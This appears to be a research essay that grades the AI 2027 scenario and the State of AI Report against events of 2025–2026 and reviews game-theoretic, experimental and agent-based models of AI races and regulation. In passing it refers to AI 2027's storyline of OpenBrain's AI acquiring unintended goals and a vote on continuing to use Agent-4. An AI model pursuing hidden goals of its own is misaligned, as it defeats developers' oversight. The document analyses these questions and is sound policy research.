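|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Labs pour money into giant data centres | Computing power grew mostly on schedule, by the February grading | Right |
| Early 2026 | The leading lab uses its newest model for its own research before releasing it | Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April | Right |
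| Early 2026 | The leading lab answers rivals who catch up by releasing a better model | No single lab clearly led | Unresolved |
| Mid-2026 | The leading lab secures itself against top criminal hackers and insiders | The AI Futures Project judges that Anthropic and OpenAI have not got there | Wrong |
| Mid-2026 | Beijing begins to nationalise AI research around one company | Separate labs went on publishing their own models | Wrong so far |
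| Mid-2026 | Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the leading lab's model | Any such plan would be secret | Unresolved |
| Late 2026 | The US Defense Department contracts directly with the leading lab | It signed a $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 | Right, but more than a year early |

(The late-2026 chapter also has a protest of 10,000 people in Washington and a 30% rise in the stock market over the year. Neither is a decision by a lab or a government, and both stay unresolved until the year is over.)

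The Pentagon contract is the most striking correct prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed, though they said they were not at all confident, that it would be an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of contract that avoids much of the usual procurement procedure. The Defense Department's contract announcements for 16 June 2025, ten weeks after the scenario came out, list the OpenAI agreement as an other transaction agreement.

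AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about China. In the story, the General Secretary, long suspicious of software companies, gives in to the hawks in mid-2026. The labs start sharing their research at once, nearly half of the country's AI computing power goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to a single secure site beside a nuclear power station. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably have heard of such a consolidation by then, and the loosely supervised release of Kimi K3 is further evidence against one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, from that year's World AI Conference in China, describes how Chinese developers are adapting to scarce chips. One adaptation, a Huawei system designed to link up to 8,192 chips into one computer, responds to the shortage without the merger in the story.

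In the same chapter, DeepCent is about six months behind the best American models, and China has 12% of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project now estimates a gap of about seven months and still considers 12% reasonable, though it says it doesn't have a great sense of how much computing power China has. The chapter was therefore about right on China's technical position, but it wrongly predicted how Beijing would respond to it.

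AI 2027 got three of the five resolved decisions right, one fewer than a simple baseline. Somebody who assumed in April 2025 that labs and governments would carry on as they were would have expected more data centres, more in-house use of new models, no great improvement in security and no Chinese merger, and would have missed only the Pentagon contract. Five cases are too few to rule out skill at forecasting decisions, but they give no evidence of it.

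AI 2027's account of 2026 leaves out most of the decisions that surprised people that year. In the story, OpenBrain first withholds a model because of its dangers in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic did so with Mythos. Only about 200 staff and 50 officials, including Chinese spies, know the model's full abilities, and OpenBrain has no equivalent of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

OpenBrain's leaders also avoid a unilateral pause because it might hand the lead to China, whereas OpenAI carried one out in September 2026. That pause lasted only eleven days, though, so it sacrificed little, and OpenBrain's safety team was asking for much more. The US government does nothing in the scenario's 2026 that resembles the White House Accord. DeepCent makes up for its chip shortage with smuggled, older and domestically made chips, but not with data centres abroad, the loophole that the US rule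 of November 2026 tries to close.

AI 2027 also misjudged the distance between American labs. OpenBrain leads its domestic rivals by three to nine months, but in February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top US labs at zero to two months. The size of the lead affects the scenario's decisions because a lab that is six months ahead can keep its best model internal without losing its customers, and the committee of October 2027 has only China to worry about. The other American labs mostly watch until July 2027, when they lobby for rules to slow the leader down. With a rival a few weeks behind, OpenBrain would be in the position of lab A, and a vote at one company would decide much less.

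### Separate forecasts instead of a story

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten separate predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. In July 2026 they broke down the forecasts made up to 2024 by topic.

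| Topic | Score with half credit | Hits | Partial | Misses | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Biology, safety and media have three forecasts each and score 67%. The rows total 57 forecasts, two fewer than the 59 the authors say they had graded by then.

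The authors conclude that they predict the technology and its builders better than they predict dealmakers and governments. Their table only weakly supports this. The industry forecasts, which scored highest, are largely about what companies would choose to do, and the policy forecasts scored higher than the research ones. The conclusion about governments rests on four geopolitical forecasts. If one of the misses had been a hit, geopolitics would have scored 63%, level with research. Policy and geopolitics combined score 55% on ten forecasts.

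The authors also decide what counts as a partial hit, which greatly affects the score in some years. They gave their ten forecasts made in 2025 two hits and five partials, so the score is 20% or 45% depending on whether partials get half credit. They do not compare themselves with a simple baseline because, they argue, they mostly predict unusual events, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without being informative. That is a fair defence of their 57% score, but it does not show how good the score is.

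The State of AI Report's misses are more often about timing than direction. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an open part of the trade war between the US and China. The 2019 edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Kokotajlo made a similar prediction in 2021 but put the fight two years too late. Wack's planners at Shell also foresaw the right conflict but got the year wrong.

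### When one link is wrong

A wrong forecast in a forward-written scenario undermines the events after it, because the author wrote them on the assumption that it came true, whereas a miss in the State of AI Report's list doesn't affect the other nine forecasts. In AI 2027, Beijing's merger gives DeepCent the computing power to make good use of Agent-2, the model that Chinese spies steal in February 2027. The Americans try to sabotage DeepCent in return but fail, because so many of its chips are in a closed and hardened site. That helps to explain why DeepCent is only two months behind in October, and this narrow gap is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. Without Beijing's decision in 2026, much of the reason for the 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 would disappear.

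The authors could answer that Beijing is merely late. If events run at 75% of the story's pace from April 2025, whatever happens there in June or July 2026 falls due between late October 2026 and early January 2027, and the test has hardly begun. But decisions haven't kept to that clock. The Pentagon agreement, the withholding of a model and a White House deal with the labs all came before anything like them in the story, although the technology as a whole was running behind. (Hacking ability seems to have arrived early, which would explain the withheld model.)

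Governments in *AI 2027* mainly change in one way. They are slow to see how important AI is, then they "wake up" and race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement by one of the authors, has both governments waking up in early 2027, but the scenario's "China Wakes Up" chapter is dated mid-2026, so the date to test depends on the text. A government wakes up when it comes to share the authors' opinion of AI, and the authors expect anyone who holds that opinion to race. The Centre for Future Generations guessed instead that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it had sped up research threefold. In *AI 2027*, Beijing moves when the speed-up at OpenBrain is about 1.5-fold. So far events fit the Centre's guess better, though neither team has a record of forecasting Chinese politics, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges, "We aren't China experts".

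Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, and that he writes such stories partly because writing them out exposes plot holes. Lifland roughly recalls that the authors put the chance of one detail alone, the particular goals that OpenBrain's AI ends up with, at 10% or 20%. Readers do not see that figure as they read, and they get only one course of events up to the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. More storylines would show which events the authors had merely assumed, though each new author would still be deciding what Washington, Beijing and the labs do.

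## What do game-theoretic models of an AI race assume, and what follows?

In a game-theoretic model, the modeller specifies the players, their options, their payoffs and what each player knows when it acts, then works out their decisions by finding the equilibrium. The writer of a story has to choose those decisions directly. Anyone who doubts the model's result can look for the assumption that produced it, which is much harder to do with a 6–4 vote in a story.

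### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a small model that later work on AI races often returns to. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

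A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. (A lab can know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is.) Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.008. But in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

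At any shared safety level *s*, the gain from such a cut is 0.01 × *s* and the cost is still 0.005. The two are equal at *s* = 0.5, where neither team gains by changing its safety level. This equilibrium carries a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took every precaution. Neither team can fix this alone, because a team that returns to full safety while its rival stays at 0.5 wins only one time in eight.

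For any number of teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or full safety if that fraction is above 1. With five teams, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the added danger matters less to the team because it would have won only one time in five without the cut. Safety falls to 0.2. Lower enmity raises safety. At *e* = 0.5, two teams have no reason to cut safety at all, because beating the rival is worth only half as much. A larger *µ* also raises safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

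Armstrong and colleagues then changed what the teams know. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

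In every row, the race is safest when the teams know none of the capabilities. When everybody knows all of them, the leader has to lower its safety until the runner-up has nothing to gain by trying to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 1. If it set its safety at 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.3, and a 30% chance of a safe win is better than certain defeat. So the leader lowers its safety to 0.2, where the runner-up could win only by abandoning safety altogether. Lab A, with its two-week lead over lab B, halved its tests for much the same reason.

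When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks. A weak team would seldom win anyway, so extra danger in its own AI costs it little. (This produces one exception to the rule about rivals. If skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team, and the risk falls.)

### Three labs and a shared danger

In Gan's race model, labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan works out which motives make the racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months instead of the 69 months they would take under a common rule.

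In Gan's model, each lab delays for another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. If the labs decided together, the only cost would be waiting a month longer for their profits, so Gan puts the required reduction at 0.25%. A lab that slows down alone also protects its two rivals but counts only its own share of the benefit, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Slowing down also makes the lab less likely to win the market, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points.

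| What drives the labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of computing power for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement.

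Both figures are correct. The two forces multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share of the total. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including the prize. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%, which falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The split matters to a government choosing a remedy, because sharing the prize weakens the contest, while making labs pay for the danger they create weakens the externality.

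The White House Accord changes neither force. Each lab can still choose its research share, so its hurdle remains 8.3%. The Accord's audits might make safety work more effective, but the labs in Gan's model respond to safer conditions by racing harder. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the danger at the old pace fell from 75% to 63%. The labs then raised their research share from 50% to 61%, which pushed the danger back up to 66%.

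A voluntary pledge to slow down would fail too, because every lab would gain by breaking it. A lab that kept the pledge alone would achieve only 27% of the reduction in danger that a common rule achieves. The pledge's failure depends on Gan's assumption that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. No lab can see a rival break a promise and respond, so no agreement that depends on the threat of retaliation can work in the model.

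### The fear of coming second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, two states are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. Each can deploy it first or let the other go first. The AI is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. It stays under control with probability *π*; otherwise, each state suffers a catastrophic loss of *D*. In the winner-takes-all version, the state that comes second gets nothing.

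Suppose *V* = 2, *I* = 1, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 10. The state that deploys can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4, while the state that comes second can expect −0.2 × 10 = −2. Both expect to lose, but the state that deploys loses less. If ruin is ten times as bad, the figures become −19.4 and −20, and going first is still better by 0.6. The expected loss from ruin is the same for both states, so it cancels out.

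In general, a state prefers to go first once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, which is 1.25 here. Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which is 3.75. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". A larger *D* raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so a worse potential catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy against their own interest.

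Concern about safety can make matters worse. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of staying under control and its rival's only 70%, going first seems to reduce the expected harm to the world by a tenth of *D*, or 1 in this example. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the lower limit falls to zero.

But the comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than −1.4, so a state that expects its rival to wait does best to wait as well. Mutual restraint is therefore also an equilibrium with these numbers. Tan sets it aside on the grounds that, once a race is under way, a rival's acceleration is the default and not a choice that anyone can deter. If so, ruin is equally likely whatever a state does, and its size cannot affect the decision. The cancellation therefore depends on that premise about the rival, and not only on both states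 sharing the catastrophe.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first guarantees the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share raises the lower limit from 1.25 to 6.25, the level at which a planner who counted both states' losses would deploy. The second requires a state to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to equal twice the loss from ruin, which Tan admits is impossible when the ruin is global, but a smaller sum would still raise the limit.

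### When restraint pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, so both may hold back. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses has no such risk. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, and both states lose *C* if the winner loses control.

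In one of the paper's settings, if two states are evenly matched and one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time. If *C* = 2, one state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both pause. Both states prefer the second, but each needs to trust the other to pause. With the same settings, racing is the only equilibrium if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

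Suppose *C* is still 2, but one state is ahead and would have an 88% chance of winning if both raced. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, while the state behind races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

A model in which catastrophe can outweigh victory has the same payoffs as Armstrong and colleagues' model, in different units, although it is presented as a departure from theirs. If the winner takes all, a catastrophe cost of *C* corresponds to an enmity of *e* = 1/(1 + *C*), so *C* = 2 means *e* = 1/3. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore has the same effect as greater goodwill towards a rival, and either makes the race safer in both models.

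Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the national AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but none shows a government giving up speed because of it or indicates whether *C* is nearer 1 or 9. The 15% risk is also a judgement, based loosely on surveys of researchers.

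The model also assumes that states lose little by pausing. When both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and the full payoff of 1. They would lose much more from a moratorium that lasted for decades, or that ended without anyone learning to build such a system safely.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*.

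The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving in step with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the danger of racing is below that amount, mutual pacing cannot last, because either firm does better by racing. A firm that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's capability keeps reducing its profits as fast as before. If the danger exceeds that larger amount, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the two amounts, both firms racing and both firms pacing are equilibria.

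With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then adds little speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, whereas in Gan's model, labs use up part of any safety gain by speeding up.

In the middle range, a simple threat can hold the firms to a safe pace: each paces as long as the other does and races for ever if the other breaks away. The threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between finishing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that cheats is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival notices. Beyond a certain lag, cheating pays and the restraint collapses.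 (If the danger is high enough, restraint survives any lag, and if it is low enough, it fails with none at all.)

Such lags occur in practice. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats a decision to stop as irreversible. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

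### Why the advice conflicts

These models share most of their assumptions, and much of the disagreement between them comes from what each assumes a rival will do when one player holds back.

| Model | The rival's response to restraint | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None, since it has already chosen its safety level | Merge teams, reduce enmity, be wary of sharing information |
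| Gan | Slows part of the way and stays there | Bind every lab to a common limit on research |
| Tan | Deploys first | Share the prize and demand collateral |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pauses too, if it trusts the other side | Consider a moratorium |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Watches, and races if it sees cheating | Make internal progress visible |

The models differ most on whether rivals should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that players are safest when they know nothing about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh want rivals to see inside each other's labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team acts once, so if it knows who is ahead, the runner-up learns only how much safety it must give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms act continuously, so those that can observe each other can detect cheating before the cheater benefits.

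In Tan's discussion, reliable inspections can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on when they happen. Early on, a state that knows its rival is years away has time to test. Near the end, a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. A government deciding whether to put inspectors in labs would need to know how much time the labs would have left to respond to the findings.

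Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a frontier they all shared. The contest and the hazard externality would both vanish, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication stops the race by transferring the capability itself, which learning a rival's score does not do. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too.

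### A race between strangers

An equilibrium describes how players would act if they calculated perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each person played the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

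Unsafe also paid more in the short run. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

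The temptation to choose Unsafe remained strong even at 90%. In a game of nine rounds, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize but face a 10% chance of losing it.

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum penalty of 90% than with 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it significantly more often, 64% of the time. How much risk people took in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

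These results fit the equilibrium predictions poorly. Among the four simple strategies the researchers analysed, everybody plays Unsafe in equilibrium at 10% and 60%, and Safe at 90%. Real players fell between these extremes in all three groups and showed no sign of switching from Unsafe to Safe between 60% and 90%.

The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers devised after seeing the data, and it is the weaker of the two main patterns. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It does not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

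The opponent's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had done so. This may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance.

An anonymous game for a £2 prize cannot show how large any of these effects would be in a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. The players could not talk, make agreements or be caught by a regulator. A setback also hurt only the winner who had taken the risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe that harms everyone, which is the main danger in the models of Gan, Tan, and Fudenberg and Koh. It is closer to a test of liability. The players' response was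 small, though a firm with a risk department might react more strongly to a 90% chance of losing everything than someone earning a few pounds online.

The experiment is more useful for choosing between types of model. People seem to respond to what their rival has just done. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, but labs in Gan's model cannot. If companies respond in the same way, a model in which every lab sets its pace once will miss both the spread of reckless behaviour and the chance of stopping it.

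### What the equations leave out

All of these models treat a state or a company as a single player with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that an American president's party is also playing a separate game, to keep power at the next election. The simplification also leaves out disputes within a government. In ChinaTalk's scenarios, Beijing's actions depend on which ministry or security service prevails, so a modeller could choose a single set of payoffs for China that matched the outcome only if they already knew which one would.

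Nobody has measured the payoffs either. Modellers choose the values for enmity, the harm from ruin and the benefit of winning, and the results can be very sensitive to them. With half the contest strength that Gan chose, the labs settle on a research share of 8% instead of 50%, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. With twice the strength, they put as much as they can into research and the chance rises to 81%. Measuring the real strength would require finding out how much a month's lead has helped labs win customers in the past, which Gan does not attempt.

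States can only deploy or wait in Tan's model, and only race or pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. Neither model includes an option like Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, or OpenAI's pause in frontier training while it presented new products. A modeller could add these options now, but only because the labs have already taken them. A game can identify the best move only among those its modeller lists, and the labs' most interesting decisions in 2026 were moves that nobody had listed. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, continuing development with more safety work, would be rational under some narrow conditions.

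A different problem arises when a model has several equilibria. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, and whenever the states in Roussel and colleagues' model need to trust each other, both a race and restraint are equilibria, so the model does not determine which will happen. The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, and those expectations depend on history, reputation and public statements.

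Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with a September 2026 call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for AI companies to pace the frontier, for which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. In the model, if the danger is in the middle range, statements like these could help move the labs from one equilibrium to the other. If it is below that range, they change nothing, because each firm would still gain by racing. Nobody has estimated the danger well enough to know which range it falls in.

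Gan's model takes its 18-month takeoff period, 75% probability of catastrophe, number of labs and effect of regulation from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and its results depend on some of these figures. Gan varied the inputs one at a time and found that if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs do not settle on a 50% research share, however strong the contest between them. They also do not settle there if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because they then choose a higher share even with no prize to compete for.

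Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates cover all possible futures, and the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher, so the surveys do not refute the 75%. They do show how much the model depends on whose judgement the modeller uses. Gan's labs face much the same danger as the labs in the AI Futures Project's example, but both examples rely on the same set of judgements, so the similarity is not independent evidence for the estimate.

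## How does agent-based simulation produce actors' choices, and has it been right?

People in Fernández Domingos and Han's race reacted to their opponent's last move and showed little sign of calculating an equilibrium. Agent-based simulation does not need actors who calculate one. The modeller gives each agent a rule of behaviour, has the agents follow their rules many times, and observes what the population ends up doing.

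The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known example of agent-based simulation by moving coins around a board, in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). The coins represent households of two kinds, which are the agents, and the board is their environment. Each household responds only to the squares around it, which form its network. In a common version of the rule, a household stays if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind and otherwise moves to an empty square. Each move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods, so it can cause other households to move. When the moves stop, roughly 70% of a typical household's neighbours are of its own kind, although the rule requires only a third. The outcome depends partly on the random starting positions, so modellers run the program many times and report the spread of results.

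In a simulation of AI development, the agents could be labs, the network could link each lab to the rivals it watches, and the environment could be the market, the supply of chips and the law. An analyst can find an equilibrium without knowing how the actors would reach it. A simulation traces their choices step by step, and these may reach an equilibrium, repeat in a cycle or never settle.

### Copying the winner

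*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) presents the most developed model of this kind for AI. The model borrows from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. A hundred developers race in pairs. A safe developer loses 1 from its payoff each round and needs 100 rounds to finish. An unsafe developer avoids that loss and works 1.5 times as fast, but a setback may wipe out its earnings. Each pair also shares an income of 4 per round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. Inspectors catch an unsafe developer in half of the rounds, and it loses its income for those rounds.

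Two safe developers split the prize, which gives each 50 per round, and each also nets 1 per round in income, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is worth 150 per round, and earns another 1.2 in income. If the chance of a setback is 60%, it keeps 40% of that total on average, or 60.5 per round. Its safe opponent earns 1.8 per round.

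Now and then a developer compares its average payoff, *f*<sub>A</sub>, with that of another developer picked at random, *f*<sub>B</sub>. It switches to the other's strategy with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

The parameter *β* measures how strongly developers respond to differences in earnings. At *β* = 0 they choose at random whether to copy another developer, and at a very high *β* they always copy one who earns more. Han and colleagues mostly use 0.1.

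If half of the developers are safe and half unsafe, and the chance of a setback is 60%, safe developers earn 26.1 on average and unsafe ones 45.7. When a safe developer compares itself with an unsafe one, the gap is 19.5, so it switches with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.95</sup>), or 88%. An unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches only 12% of the time. Unsafe development therefore spreads, although everybody would earn more if all were safe.

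Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this is rare enough that all the other developers are nearly always using the same strategy when it happens. This lets them calculate how likely the new strategy is to take over, and from that how much time the population spends in each state, without simulating each agent. The payoffs below, calculated from their formulas, show how the result changes with the risk.

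| Chance of a setback | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | Safe |

The boundaries between these cases depend on the speed *s* of an unsafe developer. Ignoring the small round-by-round income, two unsafe developers earn (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) × *s* times as much as two safe ones, where *p*<sub>r</sub> is the chance of a setback. Both are therefore better off being safe once *p*<sub>r</sub> exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% at *s* = 1.5. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Summed over both kinds of opponent, the unsafe developer wins three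 times as much, so *p*<sub>r</sub> has to exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, to outweigh that advantage. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where regulation would help. The zone grows when more than two teams compete in each race, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

The copying rule can also show which equilibrium a population is more likely to reach when there is more than one, which equilibrium models such as Fudenberg and Koh's do not determine. At a risk of 70%, an all-safe and an all-unsafe population are both equilibria. Safe developers earn more only when there are at least about 80 of them, so random experiments move the population into unsafe development far more easily than out of it.

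Han and colleagues find that regulation would do harm when the risk of a setback is below 33%, because unsafe developers earn more than safe ones even after their setbacks. This finding depends on their measure of social welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers. An extension lets a setback hurt other racers, but nobody outside the race loses anything. At a risk of 20%, unsafe development earns each developer about 10 more per round than safe development. If a setback also took 51 per round from the public, which is what a safe developer earns, that advantage would disappear.

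The length of the race also matters. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the income of 4. Being caught then hurts unsafe developers, and safe developers usually take over. Han and colleagues also find a range in which developers are too cautious and less frequent inspections would raise welfare.

### Regulators that respond

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), by several of the same researchers, adds regulation to the race in the form of fines and rewards. A later summary, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that punishing all risk-taking can lower welfare in some short races. This finding depends on the same measure of welfare.

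*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) lets developers either act independently or sign a binding safety agreement, and punishes only signatories who break it. This improved the outcome in every short race the researchers examined. The result does not support the White House Accord, which has no penalties. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers with unequal connections. When a few have far more connections than the rest, the dilemma is less severe, and a regulator can concentrate on those few.

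In these models the modeller still sets the regulator's conduct in advance. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) lets it evolve by treating users, developers and regulators as three populations, each copying its own more successful members. In some runs this copying produces an endless cycle, without any programmed rule that regulators grow lax after a quiet spell. Unsafe developers appear, and regulators gain by enforcing the rules against them. Developers then do better by complying, which leaves regulators spending resources on enforcement that catches nobody. Regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return.

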